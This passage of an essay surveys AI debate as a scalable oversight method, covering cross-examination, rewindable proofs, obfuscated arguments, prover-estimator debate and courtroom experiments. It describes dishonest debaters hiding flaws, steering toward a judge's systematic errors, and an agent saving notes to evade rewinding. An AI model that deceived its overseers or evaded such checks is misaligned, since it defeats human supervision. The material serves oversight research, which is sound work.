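The verifier can hold two provers to fixed answers by asking one of them all its questions, then asking the other one of those questions, picked at random. This catches an inconsistent pair only occasionally, so the verifier must repeat it many times. In debate, Bob replaces the random choice because he knows which question to ask.

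An even closer precedent is a three-player game from earlier work by Peterson and Reif, which Babai and colleagues mention. In this game, one player questions two opponents who cannot communicate with each other, and it also captures exactly NEXP. If the two opponents are two copies of Alice and the questioner is Bob, the game is more or less debate with cross-examination. As with PSPACE, the mathematics existed decades before anyone applied it to AI.

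### What a court can do with a witness

Courts have two similar ways to test a story, and one is to keep witnesses apart. In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders swear that they saw her with a lover under a tree. Daniel asks each elder separately what kind of tree it was. They name different trees, and Susanna goes free. In American federal courts today, if a party asks, the judge must send witnesses out of the courtroom so that they cannot hear each other's testimony.

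The other is to confront a witness with an earlier statement. If a driver told the police that the light was red and tells the jury that it was green, the other side can put the earlier statement to them. In American federal courts, the witness normally gets a chance to explain the difference. Unless the witness made the earlier statement under oath in an earlier proceeding, jurors may generally use it only to decide how far to trust the witness, not as evidence that the light was red.

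Both methods have gaps that a good liar can use. The rule about leaving the courtroom doesn't apply to the parties, so a defendant can listen to the whole prosecution case before testifying. And a lawyer can quote only what a witness happened to say earlier. In American civil cases, lawyers try to get round this by questioning witnesses under oath before the trial, but they have to guess which questions will matter.

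In AI debate, Bob can wait until the argument depends on the meaning of "the iceberg", then ask a copy of Alice from before she knew that it would matter. This would help a lawyer too, but nobody can copy a witness or return one to an earlier state.

Barnes and colleagues could not do this either, because their debaters were people, so they designed two substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the relevant round. The opponent settles on an answer, and they replay the debate from there. This only works if debaters act in good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever.

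The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice's partner and Bob's partner leave the room. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning to suit the argument, her partner reads the debate up to the earlier point and answers the same question. Bob's partner then sees both answers and tries to guess which came from Alice's partner. If the guess is correct, Bob wins the debate. This is very close to questioning two suspects separately. The researchers hadn't tested this method, and a reader soon pointed out that even a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should challenge even if it suspects nothing.

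Language models are much easier to question this way because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their 2023 paper, someone can run several copies of a model or delete the later messages from its input. Their definition lets both the judge and the debaters question the copies. Researchers still use this version, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a form in which one debater estimates probabilities for a random computation step by step while a "cross-examiner" disputes them.

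The term "cross-examination" has also become looser. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, it means that one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single mistake, without either questioning the other. The judge then reads three values, one for the disputed step and two for its inputs. Like the copies, the complete written record stops a debater from changing their story. Copies are useful when the record would be too long to write.

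### What the credit to Chelsea Voss shows

According to the acknowledgements in the 2020 write-up, a conversation with Chelsea Voss inspired the cross-examination idea, so the team didn't simply look it up. The acknowledgements don't specify whether the conversation was about trials, complexity theory or neither.

The name "cross-examination" is weak evidence that the technique came from the courtroom, since American competitive debating also has periods of cross-examination. The write-up cites no legal source, but it discusses a known problem in policy debate, one of the main forms of American competitive debating, and uses the debaters' term "constructive" for arguments.

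There is slightly more evidence that the mechanism came from proof systems. The write-up describes the copies as "not allowed to communicate", which is how theorists describe multiple provers, and Christiano and his co-authors recognised that the mechanism reached NEXP. Christiano would very likely have known the two-prover theorem. But the write-up presents the mechanism as a response to debaters who kept changing the meaning of their words, and it calls the complexity theory an analogy. The evidence is too thin for a confident account of the mechanism's origin, but the explanation that a practical problem reminded someone of a known theorem fits about as well as any other.

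### A game that may never settle

Barnes and colleagues worried that debate with cross-examination might have no equilibrium. If Alice is lying, she does best when her opponent, Bob, can't predict what she will say, but her own copies have to predict it to give matching answers. Both debaters come from the same system, so Bob can probably predict whatever Alice's copies can.

They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Teammates must make the same move or lose, and they cannot secretly agree on one. If a team always plays rock, the other team will learn to play paper. If teammates choose at random, they will make different moves two-thirds of the time.

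This game does have an equilibrium if each of the four players counts separately, because when everyone plays at random, no single player can do better by changing strategy. But training changes all the copies of a debater together. A team that switches from random play to always playing rock will stop mismatching. The other team can then switch to paper, and the first team to scissors, so training could go round in circles indefinitely.

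This matters because the 2018 proposal rests on the hope that debate will reach equilibria where both debaters are honest. The worry is less serious if honesty reliably wins. An honest debater does not need to be unpredictable, since its copies can all tell the truth, and if no lie can beat the truth, neither side gains by starting to lie. The worry is more serious early in training, when both debaters may be lying, and on questions the judge often gets wrong.

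### Rewinding a single prover

Guan and colleagues introduced rewindable interactive proofs in October 2026. These proofs also return a model to an earlier state, but they have no opponent, so the verifier asks all the questions.

The method can be understood as a version of Alice's map. The prover runs a long computation that consults a black box many times, and prepares a record of every step and answer, which is far too long to send. To read one symbol of the record, the verifier returns the prover to the moment it completed the record and asks for that symbol. The prover doesn't know which other symbols the verifier has read, so it can't adjust the record to suit the questions. An error-correcting code spreads the record's contents widely enough that the verifier can check whether the steps fit together by reading only a few symbols.

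The verifier must also check that the answers in the record came from the black box. It can't check them all, so the method needs a computation whose result stays correct even if a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. A false result then requires more than that fraction of the answers to be wrong, so a random sample will probably include a wrong one.

The theorem guarantees that an honest prover always convinces the verifier and a dishonest one succeeds at most a third of the time, however much computing power it has. Running the proof 26 times brings that chance below one in a trillion. The number of black-box queries depends on 1/ε, not on the length of the computation. After reading the program once in advance, the verifier does work roughly proportional to the size of the input and output plus 1/ε. The honest prover's work is roughly proportional to the whole computation.

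In exchange, the proof protects the verifier only against provers that the verifier can fully rewind, whereas an ordinary interactive proof must withstand every possible prover. Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if the prover has storage elsewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. That could be a serious problem for AI agents, which often keep notes in files. An agent could save a note about the last question and read it after being rewound.

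A classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit at a time was right on 59.4% of these glimpses, and a majority vote over them decided the result. In the 50 chosen images, about 31% of the votes would have had to change to alter the result. With that margin, 77 random checks would miss a false result about once in two trillion attempts, which is why the verifier needed so few.

| Glimpses in the vote | Glimpses the verifier checked | Time to count every vote | Verifier's time as a multiple of that |
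|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.06 microseconds | 6,976 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 15 microseconds | 46 |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.2 |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 3.8 milliseconds | 0.39 |
| 67.1 million | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 |

For small votes, counting is much faster than verifying. The proof starts to save time at about seven million glimpses. This comparison understates the proof's benefit, because the classifier's answers were already stored in a table and took almost no time to look up. If each answer needed a person's judgement, the proof would require 80 of them, about an afternoon's work, instead of an impossible 67 million. On the largest votes, the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct count. The runs used honest provers, so the experiment measured how much work the proof takes but did not test its protection against cheating, which rests on the theorem.

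Another experiment compared rewinding with Flock, a recent proof system for ordinary computations with no black box. A prover in such a system normally has to hash its long record to commit itself to the contents, but rewinding makes the hashing unnecessary. Rewinding also gives a cheating prover only one attempt each time, whereas a prover working alone can keep trying until it gets lucky, so the proof can use weaker and faster settings. Together these changes made the prover about twice as fast, cutting its time on the largest task from 19.8 seconds to 10.6.

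### Whether resetting the witness was new

Guan and colleagues present the verifier's power to rewind an AI model as their own observation. Their reference list includes a later post by Barnes on obfuscated arguments and the 2023 paper that defines cross-examination by deleting messages, but not the 2020 write-up. Their discussion of related work doesn't mention cross-examination. They probably reached the idea through cryptography, since they say a standard method for turning long proofs into two-prover proofs inspired their construction. But more than six years before, Barnes and colleagues had proposed questioning an AI system as it was at an earlier point.

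Courts have nothing equivalent. They separate witnesses and quote their earlier statements to try to get part of the same benefit from people, who remember what happened and can't be copied.

The mathematical side is less clear. Ben-Or and colleagues, crediting Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, remark that their model can be described with a single prover with no memory, if every question comes with the conversation so far. A language model works in almost exactly this way when someone sends it an edited transcript. Cryptographers have also long rewound imaginary provers to an earlier state inside their proofs, and have worried about real attackers who reset a smart card by cutting its power.

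Guan and colleagues themselves prove that rewinding one prover gives the verifier no more power than questioning several provers who cannot confer. Any proof with several such provers works just as well with one that the verifier can rewind, and two separate provers can imitate a rewindable one. But the imitation can catch cheats far less often. Suppose the rewindable proof asks 100 questions and lets a cheat through a third of the time. By their formula, the two-prover version might let a cheat through 99.3% of the time, and the verifier would have to run it about 165 times to get back to a third.

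Resetting the witness was new compared with courtroom practice, but mostly familiar from interactive proofs. AI added a prover that the verifier can actually reset, easily and any number of times. Guan and colleagues point out that the same method works on any program whose machine the verifier controls, so this isn't unique to AI. But cross-examination was meant to solve the problem of a debater changing what it means by a term such as "the iceberg" halfway through an argument, and an ordinary program has no such meanings to change.

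## Whether the mathematical guarantees survive the move to AI

Cross-examination makes a liar keep to one story, but it doesn't help if the story is so long that neither debater can find what is wrong with it. OpenAI's researchers ran into this problem next, which exposed a weakness in the theorem behind the 2018 proposal. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no AI system has, and that the judge always gets the last, simple question right, though everyone makes mistakes.

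If no part of the theorem holds without those assumptions, debate took little more than an analogy from complexity theory. Some of the work on debate is new mathematics if researchers had to prove new theorems to replace the original, though that work came after 2018.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Irving describes the problem's origin in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. Barnes kept finding ways for liars to win the debates about physics puzzles and changing the rules to stop them, until she found one that the team couldn't stop. The liar would give a false argument with many parts that sounded true, and neither debater knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could only say that there must be one somewhere, and the liar could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw ought to be able to point to it. Barnes and Christiano wrote this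 up in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice's argument splits into ten claims, each of those into ten more, and each of those into ten small steps. Her conclusion depends on all 1,000 steps being true, and one is false. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong because he worked out the answer another way, but he doesn't know which step is false. At each level he has to guess which of ten claims contains the mistake, so on average he reaches the false step in one debate out of 1,000 and Alice wins the rest.

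An honest Alice with 1,000 true steps would win all 1,000 debates. The judge sees only one path through the argument in each debate, so her argument looks almost identical to one with a hidden mistake. The judge could side with Bob whenever he says that a long argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but then Bob could defeat every long argument, including the true ones.

A more capable Bob might not do much better. In their paper on avoiding obfuscation, Brown-Cohen and colleagues repeat an example from Barnes about prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice splits the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but to find out which,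 Bob would have to factor the number. The security of RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to do that in a reasonable time.

The example itself is harmless because the judge could also run the quick test. The worry is about questions for which the judge has no such test.

The 2018 theorem gave no warning of this. A Bob with unlimited computing power would simply factor the number.

### Writing out the whole argument

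In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the honest debater to a manageable amount of computing but allow the dishonest one an unlimited amount. In return, Alice, the debater making the claim, must be able to write out her full argument in steps small enough that a patient person could check every one. Her opponent, Bob, then names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge rules on that step alone.

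Alice can't hide a mistake in such an argument. If it has 1,000 written steps and a person could judge any of them, Bob can go through all 1,000 himself and predict how the person would judge each one. The argument about the 600-digit number doesn't meet this requirement, because the claim that no number in a range divides it covers far too many numbers to write out one by one.

"Doubly efficient" means that the work stays manageable for both the honest debater and the judge. The first theorem covers any computation that takes *T* steps and *S* units of memory, where some steps may rely on human judgement. The honest debater needs roughly *T* log *T* steps, the judge's mechanical work is roughly *S* log *T*, and the number of human judgements is constant. For a computation of a million steps, log *T* is about 20, so the honest debater does about twenty times the work of the computation itself.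 A person still answers no more questions than for a computation of a thousand steps.

The debaters also need human judgements, but they predict these from what they learned in training, and only the judge has to ask a real person. The method therefore requires little human time, but the honest debater must predict people well.

The definition also draws on interactive proofs. Shafi Goldwasser and others had introduced doubly-efficient proofs with a single prover, for clients who pay a server to run a program. The theorems about competing provers and human judgement were new, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked one of the main ones with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. A complexity theorist could reasonably count these theorems as new results about proof systems, unlike the theorem from 2018.

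But a full written argument can take a lot of work to produce. The later paper on obfuscation describes an AI system that has written a large change to some software. In the kind of debate Irving and colleagues imagined, Bob says that one function returns the wrong value, Alice traces through the function, and after a few more exchanges they disagree only about which version of a library the company's servers use. A person can look that up without understanding the rest. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

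Irving says in the 80,000 Hours interview that people and models often guess an answer from many heuristics and make up the reasoning afterwards. A system that reached its answer this way may have no complete argument to write down, even if the answer is right.

### Putting odds on each claim

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras first released in 2025, goes back to splitting claims into smaller ones. Bob's job is now easier because he only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

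The protocol works roughly like this:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. If Bob's new figures don't fit his old one, and Alice correctly said which way the old one was wrong, she gains and he loses by the size of the gap. If she picked the wrong direction, she loses.
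5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with that claim.
6. At the bottom, human judgement replaces Bob's new figures, and the last reward depends on how far his estimate was from it.

Now suppose that Alice uses an obfuscated argument with ten claims, one of which is false, and that neither of them knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. Taken together, his figures mean that Alice's conclusion is certainly wrong. To profit, she has to find a claim for which 90% is a bad estimate, and she can't. If she picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, this is what happens once the truth comes out:

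| Claim that Alice picks | How often | Her gain |
|---|---|---|
| One of the nine true claims | 9 times in 10 | 0.1 |
| The false claim | 1 time in 10 | −0.9 |

On average, she gains nothing. In the older kind of debate, the same ignorance let her win 999 times out of 1,000.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that takes only moderately more computing power and produces probabilities she can't, on average, tell from the truth. Alice then has almost nothing to gain beyond a small reward at the start, which she gets more often if she answers correctly more often.

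An honest Alice must also be able to beat a dishonest Bob. If he gives a true claim a low probability, she repeatedly chooses the smaller claim where his estimate is furthest from the truth. Either he corrects himself along the way, which makes his estimates inconsistent with each other, or human judgement of the final claim shows that he was wrong. The rewards grow with each round, so catching him late outweighs all her earlier losses.

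Bob can still escape, though. Suppose all ten of Alice's claims are true, and Bob wrongly says that her conclusion is certainly false. He can call each claim 90% likely and insist that exactly one is false, so each figure is off by only ten percentage points. When Alice splits one of the claims into ten more, he can call each of those 99% likely, and his error shrinks again. An honest Bob would give the same figures for an obfuscated argument, so the protocol cannot treat the two cases differently.

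The theorem's guarantee that honest provers win therefore holds only if their arguments are stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion has at most a *ρ* × *ε* probability of being wrong whenever each supporting claim has at most an *ε* probability of being wrong. A chain of ten claims that must all hold has a *ρ* of 10, since ten 1% risks can add up to 10%. The paper's example of a more stable argument is that a drug works because two-thirds of studies find it effective. A quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies) would have to be wrong before they lost their majority, so *ρ* is 4 however many studies there are.

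The size of *ρ* strongly affects how many debates training needs. If claims split *d* times, developers may need on the order of *ρ* to the power *d* debates before the rewards are informative. With six levels, ten-step chains would take about a million debates, which is no better than having Bob guess, while arguments as sturdy as the drug example would take about 4,000.

### What the new theorem leaves out

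Stability affects only how useful the protocol is. When arguments are unstable, an honest Bob can still defeat the false ones, but the true ones lose too. Mathematical proofs are the obvious example, because one bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters write mathematical claims in Lean, so a computer can check them, and using debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. That seems sensible, but many arguments about software or engineering are as fragile as proofs and much harder to write in Lean.

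The conditions are also strict. One version of the theorem says that if training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can, Alice will answer more than 95% of questions correctly. With six levels and a *ρ* of 4, this requires that, on all but about one question in 1.6 million, Alice has a stable argument and knows the answer to every claim in it. Both players must also come within a similarly tiny margin of their best possible play. Milder conditions might be enough in practice, but nobody has proved that they would be.

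Bob's extra effort is "moderate" only if each claim splits into very few parts. The bound on his computing power includes a factor of 8 for every part, so three parts multiply the bound by 512, and ten multiply it by more than a billion.

The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but gives no practical way to find it. It builds the strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers. According to the paper, nobody could run this procedure, because getting those answers would take an exponential amount of computing. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something as good. Reinforcement learning often settles on strategies that are some way from an equilibrium, so there is a gap between the theorem and its use.

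The first version of the paper also contained a mistake. It defined stability using the probability of each claim given the others, and the main theorem didn't follow from that definition. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, fixed it by using the probability of each claim on its own, and became co-authors of the July 2026 version. The theorem was new, unlike the textbook result about PSPACE that Irving and colleagues used in 2018.

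Irving doesn't think it settles the matter. He told 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem", and said that amplification and other methods in which AI systems help supervise themselves will probably run into it too.

### A judge with no formula

Human judgement causes a different difficulty for proof systems. A developer can ask a radiologist whether a scan shows a tumour, but can't write down the formula the radiologist used. Complexity theorists would call the radiologist an oracle, meaning a black box. They say a theorem relativizes if it holds whatever the oracle is.

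Suppose an AI system claims that the radiologist would clear every one of a million scans, but the radiologist would in fact find a tumour in exactly one. A verifier with a single prover can have the radiologist check a hundred scans chosen at random, but this has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the false claim.

Shamir's polynomials would make random checks like these effective for an ordinary calculation. But building the polynomials requires a formula for each step, and there is no formula for the radiologist. IP = PSPACE therefore does not relativize. Neither does the PCP theorem, which is about proofs that a verifier can check by reading only a few bits.

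Two debaters can easily avoid this problem. Bob names the scan with the tumour, and the radiologist looks at it. The halving argument behind the 2018 theorem works the same way, because it narrows a dispute to one step regardless of how that step works. If that step is a human judgement, the judge makes it.

According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that researches AI risks, wrote that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". This seems right for supervising work that only people can judge, but it is too strong as a general rule, because some tasks, such as running a known program correctly, are precisely defined and involve no human judgement.

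The rule excludes the results that made interactive proofs famous, which is awkward for anyone who thinks of debate as an application of interactive proofs. According to Guan and colleagues, it also excludes the theorem that two separated provers can prove everything in NEXP. It probably doesn't exclude debate with cross-examination, since Bob looks for the inconsistency himself and doesn't need polynomials. Some of Feige and Kilian's results about competing provers are also in doubt, because their short games for PSPACE rely on algebra that doesn't relativize, as the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues notes. The oldest result, from the 1970s about alternating machines, survives best.

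### Doing without an honest debater

These theorems guarantee that an honest debater can win, but they don't cover debates in which both debaters are dishonest. Chen and colleagues try to remove the second debater, so that the verifier doesn't have to rely on one of two powerful systems being honest.

They can't do this for every question. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient single-prover proof works for all computations that consult an oracle. Much as with the scans, if one wrong answer from the oracle can change the result, the verifier has to check nearly all of its answers.

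Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers are wrong, so random checks are enough. In their most efficient protocol for robust computations, the number of human judgements grows only in proportion to 1/*ε*. They argue that this condition, later adopted for rewindable proofs, is natural when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that depends on every judgement being right isn't very reliable.

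This is convincing for a question such as what a survey of the evidence on a drug shows. It is less convincing for a long legal contract, the opening example in the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate. Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses, and one of them would bankrupt the client. That clause alone determines whether the contract is acceptable, so *ε* is less than one in 10,000 and the verifier has to read practically everything. The paper mentions companies and governments that lost millions because of misplaced commas.

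Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority view. This protects against careless readers, but a dishonest prover can still hide a single bad clause. If 100 people each read the same 10,000 clauses, they give a million answers, and the prover needs to misreport only about 50 of them, or one in 20,000, to make the bad clause look fine.

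Robustness and stability rule out similar arguments, but the two protocols make different errors when these conditions don't hold. Prover-estimator debate may reject a true answer if the argument for it is fragile, while a single-prover proof may accept a false answer if the developer wrongly believes that the task is robust.

Chen and colleagues also consider an oracle that is itself a low-degree polynomial. One question to the oracle is then enough, even if the computation isn't robust. They show that a database can be put into this form, and hope to extend the idea to any oracle that a simple machine learning model could learn to imitate. It is an open question whether such a model could learn to imitate human judgement.

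Some of these protocols depend on cryptography. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a computer has checked the proof. The 2018 debate theorem still holds because it assumes nothing about which problems are hard. But Guan and colleagues mention AI results against the hypothesis as a sign that cryptographic assumptions are coming under pressure. This favours proofs that need no cryptography, such as their rewindable ones.

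### Checking an answer without seeing the evidence

By 2026, questions about supervising AI had led to theorems that complexity theorists had previously had little reason to look for. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, start from the problem of confidential data, such as when a company uses an AI system to design a drug and wants to convince a partner that the molecule works without revealing its structure. Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Such proofs exist for ordinary computations, but the claim about the drug depends on laboratory tests, which serve as the oracle.

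They prove that no method can do this for every computation that consults an oracle, even if the partner has plenty of time. A small version of their argument has about a million possible molecules and 20 tests, with each result as random as a coin toss. The company claims to have a molecule that passes all 20. There is about a 37% chance that no such molecule exists. If none does, a dishonest company can pick one at random, pretend that it passed, and send exactly the messages that an honest company would have sent about a molecule that did pass.

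The partner can expose the lie only by asking the laboratory about that particular molecule, which requires knowing its structure. If the molecule had really passed, the partner would have received the same messages and had to ask the same question, so a method that reliably catches lies also makes honest companies reveal their secrets.

Adding an opponent doesn't help. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only the honest debater knows it, Chiesa and colleagues show that the same impossibility applies, even when the opponent and the judge follow the rules.

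They get round this by having the oracle attach a digital signature to each of its answers. The company can then prove that it holds 20 genuine results for one molecule without showing the results or the molecule. They point out that signatures also offer a new approach to scalable oversight, since the verifier needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation and only has to trust whoever signs. This works well when the oracle is a laboratory or a database, but it helps much less when the oracle is a person, who would have to make and sign every judgement in the computation. Debate was supposed to save most of that work.

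The prover-estimator paper also contributed to theory outside AI. Its proof needed a way to construct probabilities that a given set of observers can't tell from the truth. An existing method did this, but the computation it required grew with the size of the debaters' neural networks. The paper's new method avoids that growth, although the computation it requires grows faster with the number of possible outcomes.

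Compared with 2018, when a sentence pointing to a textbook was enough, the borrowing now goes in both directions.

### When the judge is wrong in the same way every time

The theorems don't show that the oracle's answers are right, just as a physician's signature shows only that the physician gave an answer. If the oracle stands for human judgement, the correct result is by definition whatever the computation gives with that oracle, even if those judgements are mistaken.

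The judge who thinks that 9 is prime lets Alice win with her false total of seven. By that judge's standards, her figures are correct at every stage and she deserves to win, so the theorem holds even though her answer is wrong.

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues allows for a judge whose answers vary, and treats each answer as an independent toss of a weighted coin. If people get a question right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority answer of 101 people will almost certainly be right. But a majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that everybody shares, which are the ones debaters learn to exploit.

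Even rare mistakes of this kind can let a dishonest debater win. Suppose a debate could end on any of a million simple questions, and the judge is reliably wrong about one in 1,000. A lie would then win on 1,000 questions, and a strong debater will learn to steer the debate toward them. Irving gives a similar example from Go in the 80,000 Hours interview. A program that trains only against a weak opponent learns to exploit that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one.

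Robustness gives some protection against the judge's mistakes. If a result stays correct when up to 1% of the judgements are wrong, and the judge gets 0.1% of them wrong, the result is right even if the mistakes are systematic. But an AI system that writes the document under review can fill it with the kind of passage that the judge gets wrong.

Irving published ideas for working around systematic human errors in 2025. The prover-estimator paper cites them but still lists the problem among those that future protocols need to solve.

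The same problem appears in UK AISI's 2025 paper *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Irving co-wrote. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. This one rests on four claims: that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate means being mostly honest, that the system won't become much less honest once in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors.

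The theorems bear mainly on the second claim. Even there, UK AISI says that before debate could reliably reward the right behaviour, it would need a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and some guarantee that training explores enough strategies. Without that guarantee, a system that seems to be playing well may have failed to discover, or avoided, a better way to play. Developers would then have to keep training the system while it is in use, and the argument covers only settings where no single mistake could do irreparable harm.

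### The case against relying on theorems

A sceptic could point out that the most serious known problem with debate was discovered when people debated physics puzzles. Theorists had missed it because the theory of the time assumed it could not happen. They later explained it well, but there is no particular reason to think it was the last problem of its kind.

Irving concedes much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody can currently prove that a scalable oversight method would work reliably, even in a toy model of superintelligence. He also says that today's models can keep up an adversarial exchange for only a few turns before their accuracy decays, so experiments can't yet show how a debate of dozens of turns would go. He concludes that theory is more necessary, because a mathematical model is one of the few ways to study systems that don't exist yet. He also expects AI to speed up such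 work, since a computer can check a proof. This is a fair argument for doing the mathematics, but it gives little reason to trust a particular protocol.

Some critics doubt the whole effort to align AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, debated Irving in public for 90 minutes in August 2026. He opened by saying that he expects aligning superintelligent systems to be beyond current human institutions, or any that closely resemble them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. The LessWrong user gustaf (2026) wrote up the debate in *Transcript*.

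That forecast could be right even if every theorem about debate is correct. A proof that a protocol works under certain conditions is useful only if somebody checks that the conditions hold and companies then choose that protocol over faster ones. Irving thinks the methods that work may well be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, perhaps by a factor of two to ten, and that companies racing each other would find this hard to accept. He hopes that even a little government coordination would be enough to change that.

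## Whether argument between opponents helps a weaker judge

The theorems about debate assume the judge's ability. Experiments are needed to test whether people or weaker models choose better after hearing two opponents argue, and researchers were already running such experiments on legal cases in the early 1970s. If debate is courtroom procedure applied to AI, the findings from those experiments should also hold for AI debaters.

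### Lawyers who had to buy their facts

The best-known of these experiments come from the University of North Carolina, where John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, worked with a graduate student, Allan Lind. In 1972 they reported that decision makers who had come to expect guilt before a case began were less swayed by that expectation when two opposing lawyers presented the evidence.

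Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, then tested the claim that partisan lawyers uncover more facts. They had 104 first-year law students play lawyers in a case where two friends who gambled together had met in a tavern, and one had knocked the other down and been stabbed by him with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether the stabbing was self-defence. Each student had five chances to buy facts from the experimenter, at a price that rose with every purchase, and then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

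Half the students represented one of the two men and expected to earn more if he won. The researchers told the other half to help the judge decide fairly and accurately. They also controlled how much of the evidence a student found would favour their side.

Partisans bought significantly more facts than neutral lawyers only when the evidence was going against them. When two partisans faced each other over lopsided evidence, the one with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average and the one with the stronger case bought 17. Only 25% of the facts they found supported the weaker side, but partisans told the judge almost nothing that hurt their client. The judge should therefore have heard about 7 facts favouring the weaker side (a quarter of 27.5) and about 13 favouring the stronger side (three-quarters of 17), which would make the weaker side's share about 35%. The measured share was 36%.

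| Lawyers in the case | Client's share of facts presented, if 25% of facts found favour the client | If 50% do | If 75% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral lawyers | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| A partisan for the client and a neutral lawyer | 33% | 60% | 88% |
| Two opposed partisans | 36% | 50% | 64% |

Two partisan lawyers also gave the judge no more separate facts than two neutral lawyers did. The average number of facts ranged from 18.1 to 20.3 across the conditions.

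The experiment ended before any judge gave a verdict, so it can't show which procedure was more accurate. The extra searching would give the judge a more accurate picture if bad luck had turned up too little evidence for the weaker side, but too favorable a view of that side if its case was simply weak. The middle row is easier to interpret, because a lone partisan tilted the evidence by about ten percentage points whatever the facts were.

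In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), Block, Parker and colleagues compared the two procedures more directly by measuring how often each brought out a hidden fact. Questioning by the judge brought it out more often when only one party had any idea of it, while the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had a clue to it. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (2000), Block and Parker then used their data on cases where the fact never came out to test Shin's prediction that the two kinds of judge would treat silence differently.

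### Feeling fair and being accurate

According to Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, experimental subjects invariably prefer adversarial trials when they have a choice, even if their own countries use inquisitorial ones. This preference is poor evidence that adversarial trials are accurate. The law students' adversarial cases gave the judge no extra facts and represented the balance of evidence less faithfully, and people might well prefer a procedure that gives the underdog a better chance.

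Students acting as partisan lawyers rated their own conduct as less fair than those acting as neutral lawyers rated theirs. Neutral lawyers also rated partisan opponents as less fair than neutral ones, unless most of the evidence supported the partisan's case. The neutral lawyers' ratings of their opponents therefore seem to have depended partly on whether they agreed with them.

Arguing for one side can also mislead the advocate. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing an adversarial role leads lawyers to read the evidence in whatever way suits that role. The 1973 data contain a hint of this. Partisans who faced other partisans passed on slightly more facts that hurt their own client, especially those who most overestimated their case. Lind and colleagues suggest that these students had mistaken harmful facts for helpful ones.

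### From pixels to hidden stories

In 2018 no AI system argued better than people do, so Irving and colleagues gave their debaters information that the judge lacked. They describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

In the paper's handwritten-digit game, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six randomly chosen pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest program and a lying one chose them. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The test was demanding because the liar could try all nine false digits and won if any of them fooled the judge. But random pixels were a lenient comparison, since almost any helpful way of choosing them would do better.

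Most of the successful lies passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels with ink on them. An honest player could not point to the blank pixels that would have shown a 5 was not an 8.

Later experiments mostly replaced the digit with a story. Julian Michael, who worked on several of them, explains the design in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Only the debaters have read the story, which is 5,000 to 8,000 words long. They can show the judge short quotations, which the system certifies as genuine.

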